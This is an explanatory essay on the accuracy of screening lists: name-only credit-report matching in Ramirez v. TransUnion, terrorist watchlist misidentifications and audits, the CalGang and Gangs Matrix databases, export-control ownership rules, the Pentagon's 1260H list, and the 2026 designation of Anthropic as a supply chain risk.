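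The dealer had sent TransUnion Ramirez's full name, birth date, address and Social Security number, but TransUnion searched only his first and last names, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *New rules Ramirez v. TransUnion*, which is written for lawyers who bring such cases. The National Law Review reported that the search software came from a vendor called Accuity and returned a hit on a name alone. The Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling, *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), states that TransUnion could have run more accurate searches. Another appeals court had put TransUnion on notice in 2010 that searching this way violated the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

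The salesman refused to look into the match any further, although he could have compared the birth dates in seconds. Like the building firms, the dealer had little reason to check, since selling to a listed person risks a heavy fine and turning away a namesake means losing only one sale. Plaintiff Magazine reports that Ramirez's trial lawyers said TransUnion charged merchants an extra fee for each report with a match. If so, it earned the fee whether or not the match was correct.

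The Ninth Circuit wrote that TransUnion had wrongly added OFAC alerts to thousands of people's credit reports. Nobody can calculate the false-positive rate without knowing how many names the software checked, but the alerts' precision was probably close to zero, because people on the OFAC list seldom apply for American car loans, since American businesses must turn them away. The alert about Ramirez was literally true, since his first and last names matched, but it was useless as evidence that he was either of the listed men.

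### Who could sue

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. He claimed, among other things, that TransUnion had not used reasonable procedures to ensure the files were accurate. A jury awarded the class $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit cut to $40 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists by credit agency* (2021).

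In June 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. According to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, only someone "concretely harmed" by a violation of the Act may seek damages from a private company in federal court. The Court accepted that the 1,853 class members whose reports TransUnion had sent to outside businesses had suffered concrete harm. The other 6,332 had alerts in their files, but JD Supra explains that TransUnion had not given those files to any outside business during the period in question. These members therefore could not sue over the inaccuracy.

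Ramirez had trouble getting a car loan, was embarrassed in front of his family and cancelled a holiday because he was worried about the alert. No other class member submitted evidence of similar harm, according to Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021).

In his dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas called TransUnion's misconduct "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress". Justice Elena Kagan objected that the Court was, for the first time, barring a class of plaintiffs whom Congress had allowed to sue (Barker, 2021, *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*).

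The majority had a point, because an alert that no lender has read has not yet caused anyone to lose a loan. But each of the 6,332 was in the same position as Ramirez before he went to buy a car. The decision also weakens the incentive to check, because a credit bureau in TransUnion's position would owe damages for only about 23% of its alerts even if all of them were wrong. The Court decided who could sue but did not decide whether name-only matching was acceptable. The Ninth Circuit returned the case to the trial court that August in *Sergio Ramirez v. Trans Union LLC* (2021).

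In November 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* advised that a company that matches records to people by name alone is not using reasonable procedures, and the Bureau announced that the practice was illegal. It withdrew the opinion in May 2025, but this did not change the Fair Credit Reporting Act itself.

Another company may have had the same problem as TransUnion. In a lawsuit in the Southern District of California, a man alleged that the company's credit report, prepared for his mortgage application in 2019, had matched him to a listed resident of Mexico. He said the listed man's name, birth date and address were all very different from his own.

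### Misidentified travellers

The US government's terrorist watchlist produces the same kind of error on a larger scale. The FBI's Terrorist Screening Center, since renamed the Threat Screening Center, began running the list in December 2003. Over the next 26 months, airlines, border officers, consulates and police sent the center tens of thousands of possible matches that they thought were real or could not resolve themselves. About half were misidentifications, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006).

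The software's own precision was probably well below 50%, because airlines and border officers had already cleared many people by comparing birth dates or other details. They generally had no statistics on how many. They were supposed to refer clear matches to the center, so most of the people they cleared were false matches. Even so, GAO thought misidentified people were probably a small fraction of everyone screened. Border officers alone handled 431 million crossings in fiscal year 2005.

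Most of the people affected were delayed. A traveller with a name like one on the No Fly list usually could not check in online or at a kiosk, and some missed their flights. At the border, officers could hold someone for several hours while they worked out who he was. Two international flights, in December 2004 and May 2005, diverted because of passengers who turned out not to be on the list.

Someone in this position can't get his name removed from the list, because the entry belongs to somebody else. The TSA instead kept a "cleared list" of people who had sent extra personal details to prove they were not the listed person. GAO later found that airlines did not use it consistently, and people on it still had to go to the ticket counter. Border officials had a better remedy, which they began using in February 2006. When they had stopped the wrong person, they noted this in their own records,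 using details they had already collected. By September they had made more than 10,300 of these notes and avoided more than 7,200 unnecessary inspections.

Fingerprints would tell most namesakes apart, but only if the government had prints from both the innocent traveller and the listed person. The center's officials told GAO that collecting prints from innocent people would raise serious privacy concerns. They also lacked prints for many people on the list, some of whom they knew about only from intercepted communications.

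### What birth dates changed

Until 2009 each airline compared its own passengers with the lists. The TSA began taking over this work that January through Secure Flight, under a rule that required passengers to give their full name, sex and date of birth. People the government had already cleared could also enter a "redress number" when they booked, instead of explaining themselves at the counter.

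Every watchlist record had a date of birth, so passengers' newly collected birth dates could rule out many namesakes. A 2004 TSA test had found that using them would reduce wrong matches, and the agency said the false-positive rate in its January 2009 trials met its target. It did not publish the rate, so outsiders don't know how much birth dates helped.

The TSA also accepted some missed matches. A contractor tested the system with a made-up passenger list and watchlist, allowing a wider gap between birth dates than the TSA did. Secure Flight missed some of the matches the contractor had identified. TSA officials judged that these misses did not pose an unacceptable risk and said that a wider range would create too many wrong matches. The published account doesn't contain the numbers needed to judge whether that was a sensible choice. A listed person could also give a false birth date when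 booking, a weakness the TSA said it was working on.

GAO recommended that the TSA regularly check for both kinds of error. Five years later, GAO's *Secure Flight* reported that the agency still lacked timely and reliable information on all the matching errors it knew about. GAO also noted in 2014 that passengers could still be flagged if their name and birth date were both similar to those of someone on a list.

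Complaints suggest that misidentification has become less common. In 2006, GAO found that most watchlist complaints came from misidentified people. From December 2021 to September 2023, US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent about 20,000 complaints to the government's travel redress office. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) reports that only 289 of these involved people who were on the watchlist or had been mistaken for someone on it, and that 21 of the 289 were cases of mistaken identity. These figures exclude foreign visitors and everyone who did not complain. Some earlier victims may also have stopped complaining because they now had redress numbers.

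### What an "encounter" counts

In January 2018 the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security announced that Homeland Security had "2,554 encounters with individuals on the terrorist watchlist" in the previous fiscal year. The wording sounds as if officers met 2,554 terrorists, or at least 2,554 people on the list.

A watchlist encounter begins with a possible match. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026) explains that the officer then contacts the Threat Screening Center, which tries to decide whether the match is positive or negative. An encounter can be a traffic stop, a border inspection, or an official reading a visa application from someone who never travels.

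Panduranga (2018), in *Trump Administration's Watchlist Data Overstates Terror Threat*, argued that the 2,554 encounters might include inconclusive matches, paperwork and repeated stops of the same person. For example, Senator Edward Kennedy, whose name resembled one on a list, had five encounters in about a month. Panduranga conceded that the departments might have counted more narrowly, but they did not define "encounter".

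If half of the 2,554 were misidentifications, as in GAO's 2006 figures, and each listed person was encountered twice, the total would represent only about 640 listed people. Anyone who uses such a figure needs to know how many matches the center confirmed and how many different people they involved. For its 2026 report, GAO obtained data on confirmed matches by state and local police, but the FBI considered the numbers too sensitive to publish.

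Encounter counts can also be too low. GAO asked 26 police departments and other law enforcement agencies, and 12 said their officers did not consistently report possible matches when they should have. An increase in recorded encounters may therefore only mean that more officers are phoning the center.

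## What audits and appeals reveal about error

Even when an airline correctly identifies a passenger as a man on the watchlist, the flag is wrong if he should never have been listed. Auditors usually look for mistakes in the list itself by taking a sample of entries, asking the list's keeper for the documents behind each one, and counting the entries that the documents don't support.

Suppose auditors draw 100 people at random from a large gang database and find adequate documents to support listing 87 of them. They can estimate that about 13% of all listings lack such documents, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 21%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true share about 95% of the time.

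If auditors find no supporting records for 13 of 100 people sampled from a gang database, they can't conclude that 13% of the people listed are not gang members. An officer may have lost his notes about a real member, or kept careful notes of a false rumour. If six of the 13 people without supporting records are members, and nine of the other 87 are not, 16 of the 100 entries are wrong.

The sample also excludes gang members whom the police never listed. To count them, auditors have to start from another source, such as court records of gang crimes, and check how many of the offenders are on the list.

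If an agency treats its list as the definition of the truth, much as the Alien Enemies memo treated its points form, the list will seem to have no wrong entries and no missing ones. Few agencies go that far, but police in California could list a man partly because he had been seen with "documented gang members", meaning people already on the list. If their entries were false, his could be fully documented and still rest on a mistake.

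### CalGang

Police across California share a database called CalGang, which listed more than 150,000 people in November 2015. An officer could generally enter someone as a gang member if the person met two of ten criteria, such as having gang tattoos, wearing gang dress or being seen in gang areas. Admitting membership to jail staff who were deciding where to house him was enough to get a man entered. Officers could also enter someone as an "affiliate" if the person associated with a documented member and an officer reasonably suspected the person of involvement in crime.

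The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) reviewed 25 people's records at each of four agencies, looking for the documents behind every criterion.

| Records reviewed at | People without adequate support | Criteria without adequate support |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles police | 2 of 25 | 48 of 213 (23%) |
| Santa Ana police | 3 of 25 | 15 of 104 (14%) |
| Santa Clara County sheriff and San Jose police | 1 of 25 | 20 of 127 (16%) |
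| Sonoma County sheriff | 7 of 25 | 48 of 119 (40%) |
| Total | 13 of 100 | 131 of 563 (23%) |

The interval of 8% to 21% is only a rough guide to the whole database. The auditors don't describe their selection as random, and they took the same number of people from each agency regardless of its size. More than half of the people whose listings lacked support came from Sonoma, so the statewide share would be lower if few other agencies kept records as badly.

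Los Angeles and Sonoma each had 48 unsupported criteria, but far fewer people in Los Angeles lacked enough supported criteria to qualify. A person generally needed only two, and the Los Angeles records averaged between eight and nine criteria per person, compared with fewer than five in Sonoma. The entry for someone whom the police stop often will therefore nearly always pass this kind of audit, because it contains more criteria than it needs.

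According to one man's entry, he had admitted to gang membership when he entered the Sonoma county jail, and police had arrested him for an offence consistent with gang activity. According to the jail's record, he had denied being a member, and the offence was resisting arrest. Police linked another man to a gang after he had asked the jail not to house him with it. The only support for his entry was that an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a listed gang member had left.

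Overall, 31 of 136 supposed admissions lacked support, as did 29 of 70 arrests for gang-type offences and eight of 11 identifications by "reliable" informants. Tattoo claims were unsupported less often, in 16 of 104 cases. But even a well-documented tattoo, such as Hernández Romero's crowns, doesn't prove gang membership.

The auditors also searched the whole database electronically and found 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when police entered them. Officers had listed 28 of these for admitting to being gang members. The birth dates were most likely mistyped, so some of the 42 may well be adult gang members, but a wrong birth date makes it harder to tell a listed person from others with the same name. More than 600 people had deletion dates beyond the five-year limit, and for over 250 of them the date was more than 100 years away.

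Unsupported entries can turn out to be true. The auditors asked three of the agencies about nine groups the agencies had entered as gangs. The agencies could support only one of those entries with evidence that the group had met the definition at the time. When the auditors followed up on the groups from Sonoma and Santa Ana, those groups did meet the definition.

CalGang's own checks covered less than 1% of its records. One Sonoma sergeant entered about 95% of his office's records and was also responsible for any audits in his region, so he would have been checking his own work. The Sonoma sheriff's office rejected the auditors' findings and objected to the standards they had applied, which CalGang's overseers had adopted voluntarily.

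The auditors found three agencies that used CalGang for employment or military screening, and at least four appeal cases that cited it to support expert opinions about whether someone was a gang member. Police officials told the auditors that an entry did people little harm, because CalGang only directs officers to documents kept elsewhere, and its rules forbid anyone to use it for job screening or as the basis of expert opinion.

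Audits that check records against supporting documents can miss errors when the documents themselves are false. If an officer invents an admission of gang membership on an interview card, an auditor may accept the card as support for the record. In 2016 the auditors found adequate support for 23 of the 25 people whose Los Angeles records they reviewed in the CalGang database. In 2020 Los Angeles police officers faced accusations that they had falsely recorded people they stopped as gang members. That July the state's attorney general barred police from using the department's CalGang records, which made up about a quarter of the database.

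### The Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Matrix database after the 2011 riots. Its purpose was to identify people at risk of committing gang crime or becoming victims of it, according to the BBC's *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. A teenager could therefore be listed correctly because he was under threat, and a housing officer who took the database for a list of gang members would wrongly conclude that he was one.

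Amnesty International raised concerns about the Matrix, and in October 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, which had raided the builders' blacklist eight years earlier, began an investigation. In November 2018 it ordered the police to comply with data-protection law within six months, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Polices Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws*. The regulator objected, among other things, to excessive sharing with other organisations and a failure to distinguish perpetrators from victims, as IAPP's *ICO finds MPS use of Gangs Matrix violates data protection laws* reports. The regulator also found that some boroughs kept informal lists of people the police had removed from the Matrix, so removal did not always end the monitoring.

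The investigation tested whether the police were obeying the law, and it gives no rate of false entries. The police later removed 374 people, but that number doesn't show how many were listed wrongly, because some may have belonged on the list when they were added and become harmless since. The London mayor's policing office (MOPAC, 2021) followed up on nine recommendations it had made, which it hoped would make Londoners more likely to see the Matrix as fair and effective.

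A lawsuit led to more removals than the regulator's order had. In November 2022 the police settled a case brought with the help of Liberty, a civil-liberties group. They conceded that they had operated the Matrix unlawfully and agreed to remove more than 1,000 people they had assessed as low-risk. They stopped using the Matrix in 2024.

The police maintained that the Matrix had "saved lives". That could be true even if many entries were wrong, since officers may have protected people in real danger. To test the claim, someone would have to compare violence among listed people with violence among similar people who weren't listed.

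### Who goes on the terrorist watchlist

US intelligence and law-enforcement agencies nominate people for the terrorist watchlist, and the FBI's Threat Screening Center accepts or rejects each nomination. The usual standard is reasonable suspicion that the person has engaged in terrorism, is engaging in it, or intends to. Preparing for terrorism or helping others commit it also counts. To be on the No Fly list, a person must also pose a threat of violence, for example to an aircraft.

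The Intercept published the government's 2013 guidance on the standard. Nominating officials had to rely on information they could articulate and rational inferences from it, not on hunches. But they did not need "concrete facts", and an acquittal did not by itself take someone off the list. American police need roughly this much suspicion to stop a person briefly in the street, but a watchlist entry can last for years.

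The watchlist includes some people who don't meet the reasonable-suspicion standard but have a connection to known or suspected terrorists, a category GAO calls "watchlist exceptions." A US citizen in this category can lose access to faster airport screening, and a permanent resident can face extra immigration checks. If the government lists a woman because her brother is a suspect, an auditor can check whether he is her brother and whether he is a suspect, but confirming both wouldn't show whether she is dangerous.

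According to another leaked document, about 680,000 people were on the watchlist in August 2013, and about 280,000 of them, or 41%, had "no recognized terrorist group affiliation". This figure is not a count of innocent people, though critics of the watchlist have used it to suggest that the government lists people for no good reason. The standard concerns what people do, and someone who plans a bombing alone belongs to no group. Analysts may also know that a man sent money to a bomb-maker without knowing whom the bomb-maker worked for. A recorded affiliation may also be false, so the other 400,000 people were not necessarily guilty. For the 41% with no recognized affiliation, the case has to rest on something other than membership of a known group, and the document doesn't specify what.

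The watchlist has since grown to more than one million people, including about 6,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*.

### Errors in 38% of the records

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General audited the watchlist in 2007, when it held more than 700,000 records. The auditors tested 105 records that the screening center's analysts had already reviewed in their routine checks, and found errors or inconsistencies in 38%.

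In 35 of the records, identifying details differed between the watchlist and the other databases that supplied or used it. Seven records had failed to reach all the systems they were meant for, so a visa official or border officer might have let a suspect through. Five had the wrong instructions for officers who met the person. (Some records had more than one fault.)

These tests did not cover whether the people had anything to do with terrorism, so the 38% is not the share of innocent people on the list. It isn't an error rate for the whole watchlist either, because all 105 records had passed a check. Unchecked records may well have been worse.

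A review of the No Fly list came closer to checking who belonged on it. In July 2006 a White House committee issued guidance on how to apply the list's criteria, and the center's staff then reviewed all 71,872 No Fly records. By the end of January 2007 they had cut the list to 34,230. They recommended moving 22,412 records to the Selectee list, whose members can fly after extra screening, and decided that another 5,086 people belonged on neither list. By the center's own criteria, more than half of the records did not belong on the No Fly list, although many of the people remained under suspicion. The Inspector General's auditors tested 15 of the reviewed records and found no inaccuracies.

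A 2008 audit by the same inspector general found that many innocent people had stayed on the watchlist long after investigators cleared them, and that officials had left off some real threats or added them late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit faults FBI's role in watch list*.

A third audit, in 2009, started from the FBI's case files instead of the list. The auditors reviewed 216 terrorism investigations and found that in 32 of them (15%), the FBI had failed to nominate suspects whom its policy required it to nominate. This is one of the few measurements of missed cases for any association screen, though it covers only people the FBI was already investigating.

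The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) based its headline *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist* on the same audit. The 35% referred to about 24,000 records that the FBI had tied to outdated or irrelevant cases. That is a serious failure of record-keeping, but some of those people may have belonged on the list for other reasons. The auditors also found more than 50,000 records with no explanation of why the person was listed, which, as the ACLU points out, made them impossible to remove.

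### What appeals can measure

GAO counted 289 watchlist complaints to the travel redress office between December 2021 and September 2023, of which 268 came from people who really were on the list. The government removed 88 of those people, moved nine to a less restrictive category and left 171 where they were.

So a third of the listed people who complained got off the list. That is not the share of all entries that are wrong, because complainants differ from everyone else. Innocent people may be more likely to complain, and someone whom the government lists without ever delaying him has no reason to. If 6,000 Americans are on the list and the 88 were the only wrong entries, 1.5% of entries were wrong. If everyone's entry was as doubtful as the complainants' entries, about 2,000 were. (The complainants include permanent residents, so the two counts may not cover quite the same people.)

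Removal from the list may not mean that the original entry was a mistake. GAO explains that someone can come off the list because he has broken off contact with a suspect, even though officials had good reason to add him. An unsuccessful complaint doesn't prove that an entry is correct either, because the officials who review it work with the agencies that nominated the traveller, and the traveller generally cannot see the evidence.

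In 2007 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reported that 45% of the watchlist records connected with complaints had needed to be changed or deleted. In that figure, a corrected birth date counts the same as the removal of an innocent person.

### Three lawsuits

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, was put on the No Fly list because an FBI agent misread a form in November 2004. He was supposed to tick the databases that should not receive her name, but he ticked the ones that should. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005, in front of her 14-year-old daughter, and held her for about two hours. She flew home the next day, and the government then revoked her visa.

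She sued in 2006. The government fought the case for years and invoked state secrets, and the agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. By the trial that December, the government had conceded that she posed no threat to national security. In January 2014, Judge William Alsup ordered the government to correct its records and tell her that she was not on the No Fly list. An auditor who compared the list with the agent's form would have missed the mistake because the two matched, so someone had to ask the agent what he had meant.

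Correcting the form did not fully clear Ibrahim. Alsup's ruling, *Ibrahim v. DHS*, disclosed that officials had put her back on the wider watchlist under a secret exception to the reasonable-suspicion standard. Their reasons were also secret, so she could not answer them.

In *Latif v. Holder*, thirteen US citizens and permanent residents challenged the government's procedure for handling complaints about the No Fly list. Airlines had refused to let them board, but the government would neither confirm that they were on the list nor give reasons. Judge Anna Brown ruled in June 2014 that the procedure denied them due process. That October, the government told seven of them that they were not on the list. It later changed the procedure so that Americans it has barred from flying can learn their status and, where possible, some of the reasons.

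Few people have used the new procedure. GAO found that nine asked for more information between December 2021 and September 2023. The government downgraded one of them, and the other eight cases were still open when that period ended. In 2019 an appeals court found the procedure adequate for the remaining plaintiffs in the *Latif* litigation, even though the government had withheld some evidence from them.

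Yonas Fikre, a US citizen from Portland, Oregon, was in Sudan on business when, by his account, FBI agents told him he was on the No Fly list. He alleged that they questioned him about his mosque and offered to help get him off the list if he became an informant. He refused and later sued. In 2016 the government took him off the list and asked the courts to dismiss the case because he could now fly. An official declared that the government would not relist him "based on the currently available information".

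In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue because the government's declaration didn't rule out putting Fikre back on the No Fly List if he did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque. The justices did not decide whether the government had been right to list him.

If the government could end every lawsuit by removing the plaintiff from the list, judges would seldom rule on whether an entry was justified. GAO reports that when someone who has complained also sues, the screening center gives agencies ten days to send any new information about the entry. A lawsuit can prompt a check that the agencies could have made earlier.

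### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Errors it can correct | Errors it leaves | Security objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that someone is listed | Entries that the person can guess the reason for and disprove | Charges the person cannot guess | A real target may hide or destroy evidence |
| Reasons for the entry | False reports, mix-ups and misread facts | Errors in evidence too secret to summarise | Details may expose an informant or a wiretap |
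| Expiry date | Forgotten and outdated entries | False entries that officers keep renewing | A patient target can wait |
| Independent review | Unsupported entries, even if nobody complains | False entries with good documents | More people see the secrets |
| Published hit rate | Screens that hardly ever find a target | Any particular wrong entry | Targets learn how well the screen works |

The objection to notifying people that they are on a list is strongest when surveillance is secret, since an FBI agent can't tell a suspected bomb-maker that he is being watched. The objection is much weaker for the No Fly list, because a man whom several airlines have refused to carry can already guess that he is on it. A California law that took effect in 2014 makes a similar distinction. It requires police to notify a child and the child's parents before adding the child to a shared gang database, unless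 this would compromise an active investigation or the child's safety.

Notifying people that they have been listed does little good if the notice is late or uninformative. The California State Auditor found that police in Los Angeles and Santa Ana had failed to give proper notice in more than 70% of the 129 juvenile records reviewed, and the letters they did send contained too little information for a family to contest the entry. Few families contested an entry, but that does not show the entries were accurate.

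Giving listed people the reasons matters most when they know something that the officials don't. Someone told "you met this man in Khartoum in May" might be able to produce a passport showing he was elsewhere. The same summary might also reveal which person at the meeting was an informant. A judge or lawyer with security clearance can examine the evidence without showing it to the listed person, but may not notice that it is false without that person's help.

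Expiry dates can remove people from a list without their cooperation and without revealing anything to them. CalGang deletes people after five years, but each new criterion police record restarts the five-year period. If a man lives in a neighbourhood that police call a gang area, an officer can renew his entry by seeing him near home. A better rule would require new evidence of criminal conduct to renew an entry, though police might then lose track of a gang member who has been careful for five years.

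Independent review can reach people who don't know they are listed. GAO recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center, which passes on nominations linked to international terrorism, review its nominations of Americans and permanent residents every year. This was one of 24 recommendations, 23 of which were still open in August 2025. Independent reviewers can keep secrets as well as the agency's own staff can, so concerns about secrecy are mainly a reason to choose them carefully. Reviewers need authority to look beyond the file, since Ibrahim's file was in order.

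A hit rate is a screen's precision, measured by investigators using evidence independent of the list. No other safeguard in the table would do more to show whether a screen is worth having, but an agency can inflate the rate by counting matches to its own list as hits. In the 2007 audit, 53.4% of more than 99,000 calls to the screening center ended in a positive match, which means only that the person stopped was the person listed. Officials can also argue that a low rate shows that the screen deters terrorists, but they would need evidence for this, since a useless screen would have a low rate too.

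Publishing a yearly total would help a terrorist very little, especially after a delay. California has begun to publish figures on its gang database, CalGang, although these cover the quality of records rather than hits. State law now requires an annual report, and the state's justice department posted the report for 2019 in February 2020, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendation 19 Responses*.

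## Listing AI developers as security risks

A company can fall under suspicion through links that a person doesn't have, such as shareholders, subsidiaries and customers who build its products into their own. The US Commerce Department and the Pentagon both list companies they regard as security risks. Each has had to decide how far a restriction should extend through those links, and what counts as evidence of a link.

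### Owned by a listed company

The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that officials suspect of illegal activity or of threatening national security (Kelley Drye, *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). An exporter needs a licence to send them goods that US export rules cover, such as advanced AI chips. The department also keeps a Military End-User List of companies whose work supports foreign armed forces.

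Until 2025, these restrictions did not cover a listed company's subsidiary if it was legally separate and not listed itself, so some listed companies traded through affiliates. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this loophole in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Under the rule, a foreign company faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if they together own 50% or more of it.

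The rule also reaches companies further down the ownership chain. Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) points out that an unlisted company restricted because of its owners counts as a listed owner of the companies it owns. In this invented example, A and Z are on the Entity List, and the other companies are foreign and unlisted.

| Company | Listed or restricted owners | A's share of its profits | Restricted? |
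|---|---|---|---|
| B | A, with 50% | 50% | Yes |
| C | B, with 50% | 25% | Yes |
| D | C, with 50% | 12.5% | Yes |
| E | A, with 49% and the right to choose most directors | 49% | Not automatically |
| F | A, with 30%, and Z, with 20% | 30% | Yes |

D faces the full restrictions even though seven-eighths of its profits go to other people. A runs E, but E is not subject to them. F gets the stricter of its two owners' terms, even if those are Z's.

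Suspicion among phone contacts weakened at every link, but here it applies to D in full. This makes sense because control doesn't shrink along a chain of ownership as profits do. If each stake were 51%, A could choose B's directors, who could choose C's, who could choose D's. A could then order D to hand over a shipment of chips, despite receiving only about 13% of D's profits. At exactly 50%, A's control is less certain because the other shareholders may be able to block its orders.

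The rule misses companies like E. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* notes that the test is ownership, not control, though an exporter may still want to look more closely at such a company. Shareholdings are at least easier to look up than influence over a board.

The restrictions apply automatically, even if nobody has shown that D ever passed anything to A. Exporters have to discover the ownership themselves, because the government's screening list omits companies that are restricted only because of who owns them. An exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out the share or apply for a licence.

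The rule was in force for only about six weeks. In November 2025 the bureau suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce, in which China suspended its own limits on rare-earth mineral exports. The truce is not evidence that the affiliates had become safer. On 5 November 2026 the bureau extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 without giving a substantive reason, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

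### Chinese military companies

The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" is called the 1260H list, after a section of a defence law for 2021. A company qualifies if it operates in the United States and is owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese army. It also qualifies if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry, according to Mondaq's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List*. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces.

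The Pentagon's first 1260H list had 47 entries. By 2025 there were 134. In June 2026 the Pentagon removed ten and added others, bringing the total to 188 by the count in Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*. The new entries include Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop large AI models, and the robotics companies Unitree and RoboSense.

Listing brings no immediate sanctions, but from 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and a ban on buying from them indirectly follows a year later (The Next Web, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*). Holland & Knight (2026) warn that a listed company is also more likely to be added to a separate Treasury list that restricts American investors, so one listing can lead to another even if nobody has learned anything new about the company.

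The analyst Roger Entner said in ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Expands Chinese Military Company List* (2026) that "all Chinese companies are linked to the Chinese government", and he called the line between them "very arbitrary". If he is right, such a general link has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and can't distinguish an army supplier from a search engine. Congress set a narrower test, which requires a tie to the army or a contribution to the defence industry. However, the Department of Defense's public notice (2026) announced only that the Deputy Secretary had determined that the companies qualified, so readers can't tell from it how good the evidence was. The biotechnology company WuXi AppTec says that the Pentagon listed it incorrectly.

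In 2021 a court did examine the evidence for one entry, the phone maker Xiaomi, which the Pentagon had put on the predecessor list that January. Congress had created that list in a 1999 defence law, which also let the president use emergency economic powers against "Communist Chinese military companies", according to DLA Piper (2026). The Pentagon's case rested mainly on an award that China's industry ministry had given Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, for his contribution to Chinese socialism, and on the company's plans to invest heavily in 5G networks and artificial intelligence.

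Both facts were true, but a phone maker with no military business would have the same investment plans, and a ministry can honour a businessman without controlling his company. After Xiaomi sued, Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing in March 2021 because the evidence didn't tie the company to the Chinese army, and the government agreed to drop the listing that May.

Companies have since won some right to answer the evidence before officials list them. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of Hesai, a Chinese company on the 1260H list. It held that the label damages a company's reputation and takes away its right to compete for contracts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials must therefore notify a company, disclose the unclassified evidence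 and let the company reply in writing before they list it, unless they can show a particular need for haste.

### How Anthropic came to be listed

Anthropic is an American company, and until 2026 the Pentagon treated it as a trusted supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. A Pentagon agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to work on top-secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

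In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data on Americans. From December he and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract terms by email. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

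The two sides also argued in public, through essays, interviews and leaks. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (as the Secretary of Defense is now called), gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

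The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth announced on social media that his department would designate the company a security risk. He added that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The analysis came afterwards, in a four-page memo that Michael finished on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

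Hegseth relied on two laws, and the differences between them later decided the court cases.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, data extraction, or other manipulation |
| Which court reviewed the designation | federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
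| Result | struck down, 27 August 2026 | upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lawyers shorten to FASCSA.

### What happened to Anthropic's customers

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February made other companies suspect for doing business with Anthropic. A firm that sewed army uniforms and used Claude only to write advertisements would have had to give up either Claude or its army contracts, even though Claude could not have reached a military system through the uniforms. This is association screening, because the firm would lose its contracts for having a relationship with Anthropic, however it used Claude. The government later conceded that no law authorised this part of the order.

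The formal designations were narrower. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Here a contractor's link to Anthropic is much better evidence of danger, because a contractor who builds Claude into a military system also brings in any faults Claude has, though whether it had any is a separate question.

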